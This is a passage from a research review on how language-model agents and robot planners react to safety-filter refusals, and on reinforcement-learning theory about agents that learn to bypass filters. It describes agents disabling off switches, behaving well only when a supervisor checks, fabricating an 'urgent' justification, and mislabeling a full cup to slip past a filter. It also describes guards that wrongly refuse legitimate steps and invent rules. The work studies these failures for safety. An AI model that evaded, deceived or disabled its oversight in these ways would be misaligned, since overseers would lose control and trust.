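The definition of recovery fits only about 30% of the refusals well, those where the agent needed to complete an earlier step or get an approval. In the other cases, the agent should have made a different call or moved on, and the recovery count doesn't include either response.

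With or without feedback, agents solved about three quarters of the episodes that contained a recovery and about 35% of those that contained a refusal but no recovery. Some of this gap must arise because agents recover more easily on easier tasks, but the figures suggest that feedback led to more recoveries without making each one more useful.

### Whether reasons encourage workarounds

A planner that knows which rule stopped it can satisfy the rule or look for a call that the rule does not cover. Sankar and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B read the episodes and flag any in which a call that ran had broken the company's policy in its original English wording. The monitor had approved all of these calls. A successful workaround would look the same, since it would also pass the formal rules and break the policy behind them, though the study did not set out to measure workarounds.

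The judge flagged 9.7% of episodes without a monitor, 5.6% with bare refusals (75 episodes) and 6.5% with feedback (88 episodes). The rate was higher with feedback than with bare refusals, as we would expect if reasons taught agents to get round the rules, but chance alone would often produce a gap of that size (p = 0.30).

A breakdown of the flagged calls makes workarounds look like a less likely explanation. The judge flagged 35 calls after bare refusals and 34 with feedback in cases where the monitor did not check something the policy covered, or where the policy did not regulate the behaviour. Almost all of the increase came from calls where the monitor had a rule, and also had information that the judge lacked. For example, the judge flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming that the monitor had allowed because the simulator showed that the customer's line was abroad.

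The data still cannot rule out workarounds. The judge is one of the five models under test, and it makes mistakes. Another model call simulated the customer confirmation screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation wrongly, so an agent could have acted without real consent and still passed. The analysis also doesn't link each flagged call to an earlier refusal. Testing for workarounds would require tasks with a known gap in the rules and a count of how often agents find it under each kind of message.

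### Repairs that come with a proof

A refusal can include a corrected call as well as a reason. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that tries up to 32 small edits to a refused call and returns the first edited call that it can prove the rules allow. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can return a call that spends 40, provided that the task allows a smaller amount.

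They ran the search on the recorded refusals after the experiment. It found a proved repair for 88 of the 252 refusals that called for different values, usually in about two milliseconds. Of these, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

The agents never received the repairs, so the study does not show whether receiving them would have helped. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself. It solved the task in 16 of those 22 cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but an agent that finds the right correction by itself is probably doing well on the task anyway.

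The proof shows only that the rules allow the new call. Whether the customer wants that call depends on which edits the designers have listed as keeping to the customer's intention. An edit can also help only if the original call was nearly right. In about 84% of the refusals, the right fix was another tool, an earlier step, an approval or no call at all.

### Naming an allowed next step

When an earlier step is missing, the most useful message may name that step. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this. Claude Opus 5 translates a written manual, such as a company's travel rules, into temporal logic and a set of limits on the values in each call. Software then turns the logic into a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment chooses the results. The game is necessary because the agent cannot know a result in advance. In the paper's travel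 example, the agent must check the distance before it books, and it may not book a flight if the trip is under 500 kilometres.

At each point in the game, the software marks calls as unsafe if they break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if they bring the agent closer to finishing what the manual requires. If an agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, the monitor refuses and returns the relevant sentence from the manual, followed by the exact distance check to run first. If only a value is wrong, a solver finds a permitted one. While duties remain, the monitor also adds a reminder to the results of allowed calls and normally refuses to let the agent stop.

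Anand and colleagues compared this with three other guards. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules without suggesting a next step. Progent has a language model write rules during the task, and software checks each call against them. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call and explain its refusals. The table gives the average success rate on 47 tasks from company operations, with five runs per task. Standard errors are five to seven percentage points.

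| Guard | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 62% | 63% | 72% |
| DynaGuard (explains) | 20% | 34% | 39% | 51% |
| AgentSpec (no suggestion) | 34% | 71% | 69% | 84% |
| Progent (rules written during the task) | 27% | 66% | 65% | 75% |
| MENTOR (rule and next call) | 61% | 80% | 84% | 79% |

The suggested call seems to have helped the three smaller models most. The largest did slightly better with AgentSpec, though the difference is within the margin of error. But the guards differ in more than their messages. AgentSpec's rules came from the same translation process but use a different rule language, and only MENTOR tracks unfinished duties. No study appears to have compared a bare refusal, a reason and a suggested step on one agent with the same rules and monitor.

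DynaGuard's results show that a guard that explains its refusals can be worse than no guard. Its judge sees the calls that have run but not the ones it has refused, so it can give the same explanation for the same call indefinitely. In an airline task, Gemma 4 needed to look up flights before booking one. The judge required the user's confirmation first, although the manual requires this only for changes to bookings. The agent repeated the same three lookups until it reached its limit, with 50 refusals in a row. Qwen3 proposed an average of 13.3 calls per operations task under DynaGuard, compared with 5.3 under MENTOR and 4.3 without a guard.

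These cases come from logs of a comparison between setups that differed in several ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the missing memory. In the airline task the judge was also wrong about the rule, and a record of its earlier refusals would not have corrected that. But a guard with access to 49 identical refusals would at least have a reason to change its message or call a person.

A mistaken rule can leave an agent unable to proceed even when the monitor applies it correctly. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, gives an example from a simulated shop. The first version of a rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication. No refusal message could have helped, because the agent had no permitted way to meet the requirement. The compiler found the problem and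 exempted the two tools before the rule took effect.

Suggestions can also be less specific than an exact call. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes refusals that name the broken constraint and the data the agent should use in its next attempt, such as the record of the patient the request is about. A refusal in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an email would combine private data with untrusted input, and advises the agent not to write to outside addresses. Such a message is meant to stop the agent from trying to send the email, and offers no other way to send it.

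A suggestion's wording may also affect safety. If a message names a missing condition, an agent may falsely claim to meet it, as some agents did when they made up an "urgent" reason for booking business class. MENTOR proposed the same flight in economy, so the agent had no condition to make up.

A model may ignore the monitor's suggestion. In one simulated clinic task, the monitor blocked Llama 3.1 from giving a patient milk before checking the stock, and named the stock check as the next call. The model did other things, tried the milk again and never ran the check. Anand and colleagues then changed the probabilities of the model's next words, blocking those that would lead to an unsafe call and raising those that would lead to one that advanced the task. The model checked the stock, found cheese and treated the patient. In that set of tasks, Llama's chance of succeeding in all five runs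 was 42% with this method, compared with 9% with messages. Stronger models often did better with messages alone. Changing word probabilities also requires access to them, which many commercial models do not offer.

### When another language model judges the steps

Formal rules work well for enforcing a refund policy, but not for catching instructions hidden in a web page or requests that are harmful in some new way. Developers often use a second language model as the guard in these cases. Its judgements are less reliable than formal rules, so the agent's reaction to a refusal message can affect safety as well as task success. If the agent keeps pursuing a harmful goal after a refusal, the guard may miss a later attempt.

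Mou, Xue and colleagues (*ToolSafe*, 2026) tested how much the content of the message matters. Their guard rates each proposed tool call and writes an analysis of what has happened, whether the request is harmful, and whether the call follows from an attacker's instruction. They gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B either the rating alone or the guard's full output, in tasks where the tool results contained planted instructions.

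| What the agent receives | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Rating and analysis | 7.0% | 58.1% |

Most of the protection came from the rating, but adding the analysis prevented nearly three quarters of the remaining attacks and slightly raised task completion. Since the guard was the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that reasons can help. However, the agent was being deliberately misled, and the analysis may work mainly by pointing out the planted instruction, which is absent when a robot is stopped by a laptop.

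Mou and colleagues also compared giving feedback with ending the task as soon as the guard detects an attack. On one benchmark, with GPT-4o and the same guard model, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time either way, but the agent completed 43% of the users' tasks with feedback and 21% when detection ended the task. In a separate analysis, feedback made the agent's word choices less predictable just after a risky step. That fits the retry arithmetic, because an agent that considers more options is less likely to repeat the refused one. However, the analysis doesn't show that the less predictable choices caused the better results.

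*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a guard system that can allow a plan, refuse it, or ask the agent to revise it. If a plan mixes a legitimate task with a harmful instruction, TRIAD can ask for a revision and advise the agent which part to drop. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this using examples written by GPT-5.4, then compared it with the untrained model in the same system. The figures are averages over four agents. A direct attack puts the harmful instruction in the user's request, and an indirect one puts it in a tool's output.

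| Guard | Direct: attacks succeed | Direct: tasks completed | Indirect: attacks succeed | Indirect: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.4% | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| Untrained model | 5.6% | 26.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Trained model | 13.0% | 64.5% | 7.8% | 72.7% |

Training more than doubled the number of completed tasks, mainly because the guard stopped refusing every contaminated plan. The trained guard also let through more than twice as many direct attacks. A guard that helps the agent continue has more chances to approve something harmful.

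TRIAD allows up to three revisions. Of 1,885 requests to revise, 93.4% needed only one revision and 2.5% reached the limit. These figures count a request as settled whether the guard then allowed the new plan or refused it, so they measure how quickly the exchange ended rather than how often revision worked.

The two studies report different results for how well ToolSafe preserves the user's task. Under indirect attacks on the same benchmark, Mou and colleagues report completion rates of 49% and 58% for their two agents, while Sun and colleagues report 10% to 16% for three others. The test settings also differed, and Sun and colleagues describe ToolSafe's message as a generic hint to try safer calls, which is much less than the full analysis that Mou and colleagues tested. Scores from separate studies are therefore a poor guide to which message is best.

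Feedback made almost no difference in a test without attackers. In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave a computer-use agent 45 ordinary desktop tasks, each with something nearby that it could damage. One task was to clear the YouTube entries from a browser history without deleting anything else. Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action. When it refused one, it gave a brief reason and allowed the agent two more tries from the same screen.

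The agent finished 62.2% of the tasks safely with or without the guard. The guard reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks. It turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. Its reasons could do little to help the planner, because the guard often failed to recognise the danger and approved the step. On a separate set of actions from these tasks, it judged only half of them correctly.

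### What could carry over to robots

The findings about repetition are the most likely to apply to robots, because they concern how a language model continues a text, and a robot's planner also works from a prompt that contains its earlier steps and their results. Giving the planner reasons for a refusal should help most when the filter is a rule monitor, since "clear the laptop before carrying the water" has the same form as "identify the customer before changing the order". The need for memory also applies to robots, so software that reports a blocked route should list the routes the planner has already tried. Otherwise, the planner may alternate between two of them.

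Retries are less of a problem for software agents than for robots. A refused tool call leaves the database unchanged, so the agent can try again from the same state, as the agents in TRIAD and OSGuard did. A motion filter intervenes after the arm has started to move, so a robot carrying a full cup has to hold it while the planner answers. Nine refusals might be tolerable when an agent is filling in a refund form, but not when a robot is holding a full cup beside somebody's laptop.

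The suggested next steps depend even more on discrete calls. MENTOR can suggest an allowed call because the manual and the tools define a finite game, and little changes before the agent's next attempt. The same method could tell a robot to clear the laptop first, but it could not confirm that a particular path along the front edge of the table is free. That requires an up-to-date map and a new check whenever something moves.

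LEANGUARD's search can adjust the values in a call but, like the barrier filter at the wall, cannot determine that the task needs a different step.

Permission to try again is also harder to define for a robot than for a software agent. In an airline example from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking again. The monitor refused the second call because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then handed the case to a person and named the rule that had blocked the call. The second booking may well have been identical to the one the customer approved, but a robot's second attempt to carry a hot drink past somebody starts from a different position and at a different time, and the person may have moved since agreeing to the first.

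## When learning from interventions rewards avoiding the filter

A refusal message changes a planner's prompt but not its weights. If developers also train the planner on episodes in which the filter was running, it may learn to respect the constraint or to bypass the filter. There is a theory of when each happens in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The experiments so far used small simulated worlds, simulated vehicles and a real drone, and none trained a language model.

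### A decision process in which the filter can change the action

Most reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a probability P_S(s' | s, a) for each possible next state s', a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. In this model, the robot executes whatever action the policy chooses.

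Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process is an ordinary decision process plus one function,

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that the robot executes action a in state s if its policy is π. Without a filter, this is simply π(a | s). For a rule monitor that forbids some actions, P_A can give those actions a probability of zero and scale up the rest so that they still sum to one. For the robot stuck at the wall, the policy proposes the velocity (4, 0) and P_A gives (0, 0) a probability of one. The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting it act.

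A learner that takes P_A into account can increase its reward in two ways. It can steer towards states where the filter interferes less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy so that the filter does not change the current action, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. The policy might do this by choosing only permitted actions or by merely looking harmless to whoever inspects it.

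The definitions of "adversarial" cover good behaviour as well as bad. A robot can avoid an intervention by carrying the cup along the front edge of the table, which is compliant replanning, or by pushing the cup past the laptop on a tray, which is a workaround. The definitions do not distinguish the two because they depend only on how the filter affects reward.

### A short route, a long route and a switch

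Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a route at a fork in a corridor. The short route is worth 8 if nothing stops the robot, but it crosses an area that the filter protects. The filter halts the robot there, which makes the run worth −10. The long route is worth 5 and never triggers the filter. Some buildings also have a switch at the fork that turns the filter off. Using the switch subtracts 1, so turning the filter off and taking the short route is worth 7.

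In a building without the switch, a learner that maximises the reward it actually receives compares −10 with 5 and takes the long route, as the designer intended. With the switch in reach, the same learner can get 7 by turning the filter off, so it does. It turns the filter off whenever using the switch reduces its reward by less than 3, the difference between the unfiltered short route and the long one. The same incentive produces both behaviours, so a test in a building without a switch would reveal little about how the robot would behave in a building with one.

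A learner that ignores the filter values the short route at 8, the long route at 5 and the switch at 7. It keeps choosing the short route in both buildings, and the filter halts it every time, so it never makes a delivery. It doesn't use the switch to circumvent the filter, because in a world without a filter the switch would only lower the value by 1.

### Which learning methods take the filter into account

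Langlois and Everitt compare several objectives that common learning algorithms optimize. In an ordinary decision process, these objectives all lead to an optimal policy, but with a filter they can lead to different policies.

**Reward maximisation** means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, given everything the filter does. This objective allows both incentives. Evolution strategies pursue it by trying many variations of a policy and favouring those that score well, without modelling why.

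**Bellman optimality** uses a value Q(s, a), the total reward the learner expects after executing action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a' of Q(s', a')]

E is the average over possible next states s'. The learner then chooses the action with the largest Q. Since P_A does not appear in the equation, the solution is the optimal policy for the same world without a filter. Q-learning uses this objective, which creates neither incentive.

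**Policy value** replaces the maximum with the value of the action that comes next under the current policy. With a filter, "the action that comes next" could have two meanings:

- The virtual version uses the action the policy would choose, drawn from π. P_A again drops out, so the result is the same as for Bellman optimality.
- The empirical version uses the action the robot would execute, drawn from P_A. The learner therefore predicts later interventions correctly. However, it chooses its current action as if the filter would let that action through, so it has only the state incentive.

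In the delivery example, the filter acts one step after the robot chooses its route, and the objectives give these results:

| Objective | Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive | Without switch | With switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Long route | Uses switch |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No | Short route | Short route |
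| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Short route | Short route |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Long route | Uses switch |

If the filter instead blocked the choice of the short route at the fork, the empirical learner would keep choosing that route, because it ignores interventions on its current action.

### When the algorithms reach these solutions

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa can store their Q values in a table. After each step, they move the entry for the executed action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges with probability one to the values for the unfiltered world, under these conditions:

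- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.
- The robot executes every action in every state infinitely often.

Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also settles on the action with the largest Q. Empirical Sarsa needs this too, and its equations must have a solution, which they sometimes lack. In the paper's counterexample, they have none because the filter changes an action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. At any lower probability, that action is worth at least 2.8 and the best alternative is worth 2, so the learner should always choose it. But if it always does, the filter intervenes and the action is worth −0.8, so the learner should stop choosing it.

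The requirement to execute every action infinitely often is a serious limitation with safety filters. A strict filter never lets the robot cross the protected area, so the robot never learns the value of crossing, and the table keeps its initial value for that action. If that value is zero, Q-learning values the short route at 0, the long route at 5 and the switch at 7, so the robot turns off the filter that the algorithm was supposed to ignore. If the initial value is 10, the robot keeps trying the short route forever. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of filter that a robot near people would need, unless the learner can learn the value of forbidden actions another way, such as in simulation.

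### Experiments with a supervisor, an off switch and whisky

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to show how the algorithms differ. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and gets the other one 10% of the time. In either task, it can complete the work as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the work gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

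Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of getting the other task.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
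| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose the real task would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well in simulation, where the supervisor was checking, and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it can do otherwise. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

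Errors in the supervisor's check helped Q-learning meet its convergence condition. During training, the agent chose a random action 10% of the time, so the simulated agent failed to exploit the flaw in about 7% of checks. In those cases, the supervisor let the real agent act freely, and the agent could learn that exploiting the flaw gave a reward of 3.

The other two environments were grid worlds adapted from work by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor might permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first pressed a button that disabled the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stood on the direct path. Drinking it earned a small reward but made 90% of the agent's later actions random.

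Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. This happened because the model represents both the supervisor's interruptions and the whisky's effects as changes to the agent's actions. A learner that ignores a safety filter in this way will also ignore damage to its own motors. Ignoring modification does not make the behaviour stable either. Virtual Sarsa disabled the off switch more often towards the end of training, and individual runs switched between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

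In these experiments, the designers supplied the workaround. Langlois and Everitt also cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which a learned filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent found its own workaround by learning to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

### Interruptions that the learner should ignore

The idea that a learner should ignore interventions comes from research on off switches. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the average reward for a trip falls to 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner considers the outdoor work more important.

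They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. An interruption temporarily replaces the learner's policy with another one, such as "stop moving":

executed policy = θ I(s) π_INT + (1 − θ I(s)) π

Here π_INT is the substitute policy, and I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses whether the learner should switch to it in state s, for example because an operator has sent a stop signal. The learner switches with probability θ I(s), so θ caps that probability. Both θ and I(s) are part of the learner's software, and neither describes how often a person presses the stop button. This switching rule is one form of P_A. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates its values with the action its own policy would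 have chosen, the same change that defines Virtual Sarsa. They prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised learner that can master any deterministic computable environment, so even a very capable learner need not resist interruption. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be safely interruptible. The evolution strategy that disabled the off switch is evidence that such methods are not safely interruptible by default.

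The proof for Q-learning requires θ to stay below one during training and approach one slowly. One schedule that meets this requirement is θ = 1 − 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, about 7% of interruptions would fail to take effect. That may be acceptable for a robot getting wet, but a safety filter cannot let the arm pass over the laptop 7% of the time so that the learner can observe the result.

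The two interventions also have different purposes. The warehouse owner wants the robot to keep going outside, so it should learn nothing from being carried in, whereas the person at the dining table wants the robot to stop trying to carry water over the laptop. A robot under a safety filter should learn to respect the constraint but not to disable the filter, and neither maximising reward nor ignoring the filter reliably achieves both.

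### Rewards and penalties for blocked actions

In practice, how much a learner takes the filter into account depends on which action the designers credit with the reward. Suppose the robot proposes crossing the protected area and the filter halts it. If the software records the −10 for the executed action, "halt", the robot learns nothing about proposing to cross. If the software records the −10 for the proposal, it treats the filter as part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid that route. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the modification depends on the policy's behaviour in the current state, so it would not work for their supervisor, who tests the policy elsewhere.

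*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to score a proposed action that a rule monitor has replaced with a safe one. The learner can give the proposal a penalty or the reward that the safe action earned. If it uses the safe action's reward, it may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the monitor always replaces them with safe ones. A penalty gives it a reason to stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The monitor must therefore stay on after training in both cases.

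Penalties do help a learner pick up the constraint. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that subtracting 100 for each blocked action improved learning in a version of the game Snake with an opponent. Agents trained with a monitor but no penalty did not learn the constraints. When the researchers removed the monitor, they scored lower and broke more rules than agents that had never had one.

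*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how different penalties affected a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. A predictive filter corrected the drone's commands, and during training each correction reduced its reward by α times the correction's squared size. The table gives the average score out of 250, excluding penalties.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
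|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With weak penalties, the drone came to depend on the filter and could hardly follow the path without it. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence and lowered the score by only a few points. The heaviest penalty lowered the score to about 12 points below the best. With the filter off, every version sometimes broke the constraints, though less often with heavier penalties. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the score by up to 20% compared with training without a filter or penalty.

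The drone could only set the thrust of its four rotors, so it had no way to interfere with the filter. In the delivery example, an extra penalty for interventions can make matters worse. It lowers the value of the halted short route below −10, but the long route is still worth 5 and using the switch is still worth 7. Neither involves an intervention, so no penalty on interventions, however large, will stop the robot from using the switch.

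A penalty can even give the robot a reason to use the switch. Suppose the filter only slows the robot down, and the filtered short route is worth 7.5. The robot then gains nothing from using the switch. If the designer subtracts 1 for the intervention, the filtered route is worth 6.5, and turning the filter off becomes the best choice. To prevent this, the designer could put the switch out of reach or penalise its use.

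*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that if task rewards are never negative and interventions earn a negative reward, then for any policy that triggers interventions, there is a strictly better one that never does. This theorem has a similar limitation, because it treats the set of actions that trigger an intervention as fixed. If the robot could reach a state where the filter is off, its actions there would count as free of interventions.

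### Filters that the learner cannot change

If the learner has no way to weaken the filter, reward maximisation is much less of a problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the robot out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The paper treats the filter as a permanent part of the environment. It proves that the robot stays safe throughout training, and that the best policy in this environment gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety constraint.

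The result holds because the filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so that policy keeps its full reward. Any other policy also produces only safe actions once the filter has corrected it, so it cannot earn more. The result requires a filter that stays the same over time, bounded rewards, and training episodes that start in the safe set.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated a stopping manoeuvre before allowing each action, and the car had no violations in five training runs per task. With another filter, based on a learned estimate of safety, the car had some violations, but fewer than with the two methods that used no filter. With either filter, the trained car earned at least as much reward as it did with the unfiltered methods.

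The theorem gives a good reason to train with a permanent filter, but two of its assumptions may fail on a household robot.

The first is that nothing the robot does can change the filter. In practice, a planner may be able to edit the obstacle map, move a camera or call a software tool that changes permissions. Some systems in earlier sections had similar weaknesses. LogicGuard deleted rules that the planner broke too often, and the medical evacuation agent could approve its own requests until the researchers changed the monitor.

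The second is that the forbidden states cover everything the designer wants to prevent. If the filter tracks only the robot's hand, putting the cup on a tray and pushing it past the laptop is safe by the filter's definition. A reward maximiser will do this if it earns more than carrying the cup round the laptop, and the theorem will still hold.

### What this suggests for language-model planners

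No published study appears to have trained a language-model planner under a motion filter and then given it a way to bypass the filter. The rest of this section is therefore inference from the theory.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A trained policy with fixed weights usually does not meet this definition, because it carries on as before when its environment changes. The training process does, because training in the changed environment would produce a different policy. People also meet it, and we can tell them what has changed.

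Like the fixed policy, a language-model planner keeps the same weights while it works, but a message about the filter can change its next plan, as it can a person's. In the formal model, the message becomes part of the state and gives the planner information about P_A. It provides no reward, so it does not by itself teach the planner to prefer either the long route or the switch. The choice depends on the planner's instructions and earlier training, and only observing actual models can show which option they prefer.

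The content of the message still matters, because it can make either option easier to find. A report that gives the position and extent of the protected area helps the planner choose the long route. If the report also mentions that the filter stops working when its map is missing, it gives the planner a way to disable the filter.

Training on task success, by contrast, could produce both incentives. Suppose a developer lets the planner attempt thousands of deliveries under the filter, scores each by its result, and updates the weights to make high-scoring plans more likely. This resembles reward maximisation, because the scores reflect what the robot did after the filter's corrections. Fine-tuning the planner on its own successful runs carries a similar risk, because those would include runs that used the switch. The training Huang and colleagues used for filtered robot arms carries less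 of this risk, because the arms learned from demonstrations and earned no reward for avoiding interventions.

The comparison with reward maximisation may not hold for language models, because developers mostly train them with policy-gradient methods, which make outputs more likely if they earned a high reward. Langlois and Everitt tested an early policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in one small experiment. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy exploited this by choosing the worst action most often, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE did not maximise reward, averaging −0.54, slightly below Q-learning's −0.46. Langlois and Everitt leave a full explanation of its behaviour to future work.

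That modification responded to the policy's probabilities, whereas a robot's filter responds to a specific command. A developer would normally credit the reward to the plan that the model wrote. In that case, a filter that reacts only to the resulting commands and the robot's state acts as a fixed part of the environment. Policy-gradient updates should then, on average, push the planner towards higher reward with the filter running, including by using the switch if the planner ever tries it.

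Whether the planner tries the switch is hard to predict from these experiments. The evolution strategy needed far more training data than the other algorithms to find its deceptive policy, and a planner that never touches the switch during training receives no reward for using it. But a language model may already know from its training text what an off switch does, and could use one the first time it sees one.

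Developers may also respond to a workaround by changing the filter and retraining the planner. Langlois and Everitt identify incentives partly from causal diagrams, and Kenton and colleagues warn that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing except the learner's decision rules adapts to changes elsewhere in the system. That condition fails if developers keep adjusting the filter in response to the planner, so they would have to look for new workarounds after every change.

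## Telling a cautious new plan from a workaround

Developers can't tell a workaround from a cautious new plan using the filter's log alone. The log contains one refusal followed by a completed task whether the planner then goes round the front edge of the table or takes the water over the keyboard undetected. Counting interventions may even make the worse planner look better, because a planner that has found a gap never triggers the filter again, while a careful one may still come too close now and then.

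### Two tests that use information from outside the filter

A new plan passes the purpose test if someone who knew why the constraint exists would accept it. This test directly applies the definition of a workaround. The judge has to see the whole plan, including what happens to the water, not just the commands the filter allowed.

The harm test asks whether the new plan makes the harm more likely than stopping would. Write H for the probability of harm, estimated without the records that the filter relies on. The test looks at

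rise = H(new plan) − H(stopping)

Here "stopping" has to mean the safest stop available, such as setting the cup down well away from the laptop. If it meant freezing with a full cup above the keyboard, a risky plan could look harmless by comparison.

OpenAI gives its coding agent, Codex, an instruction that resembles these tests. A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. When it refuses one, Codex receives an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. Codex may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. "Safer" seems to mean safer than the refused action, which is an easier standard to meet than being as safe as stopping.

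### A full cup near a laptop

Suppose the rule for the dining table is that the robot must not carry a full cup within 0.20 metres of the laptop. The filter checks two things, the recorded contents of the cup and the distance d from the cup to the nearest part of the laptop:

never (cup recorded as full and d < 0.20 m)

The harm is water on the laptop. For illustration, assume that the robot spills the water on 0.5% of trips past the laptop. Assume also that the chance of a spill reaching the laptop falls steadily from 100% directly above it to zero at half a metre. Then, for distances up to half a metre,

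H = 0.005 × (1 − d/0.5)

If the robot sets the cup down at the left end of the table, H is zero. The filter passes all four of the following plans.

| New plan | Would an informed person accept it? | Rise in the chance of a wet laptop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the full cup along the front edge, 0.6 m away | Yes | None | Compliant |
| Empty the cup into the sink, then carry it across | Yes, as protection for the laptop | None | Compliant |
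| Carry the full cup past at 0.21 m | Depends on why the limit is 0.20 m | 0.29 percentage points | Unclear |
| Record the full cup as empty, then carry it over the laptop | No | 0.50 percentage points | Workaround |

Emptying the cup protects the laptop, but the person asked for water, so the plan respects the constraint and fails the task unless the robot can refill the cup at the other end. If the robot pours the water into a jug and carries the jug over the laptop, the cup is empty but the laptop is in as much danger as before.

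Passing at 0.21 metres is harder to judge because the rule has a fixed cutoff, while the risk falls gradually with distance. At 0.20 metres the rise would be 0.30 points, so the extra centimetre removes only a thirtieth of the risk. The plan is acceptable if the owner chose 0.20 metres with a generous margin, but not if the owner meant it as a bare minimum and expected the robot to stay well clear. Measurement error also matters, since an arm whose position estimate can be wrong by three centimetres might pass at 0.18 metres while its software records 0.21.

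A single pass at 0.21 metres is little evidence of a workaround, especially if clutter leaves no other route. A planner that repeatedly passes that close when it has half a metre of free table is using the limit as a target. Such a plan might still count as "materially safer" than the refused one, because it cuts the risk from 0.50 to 0.29 points, though stopping would cut it to zero.

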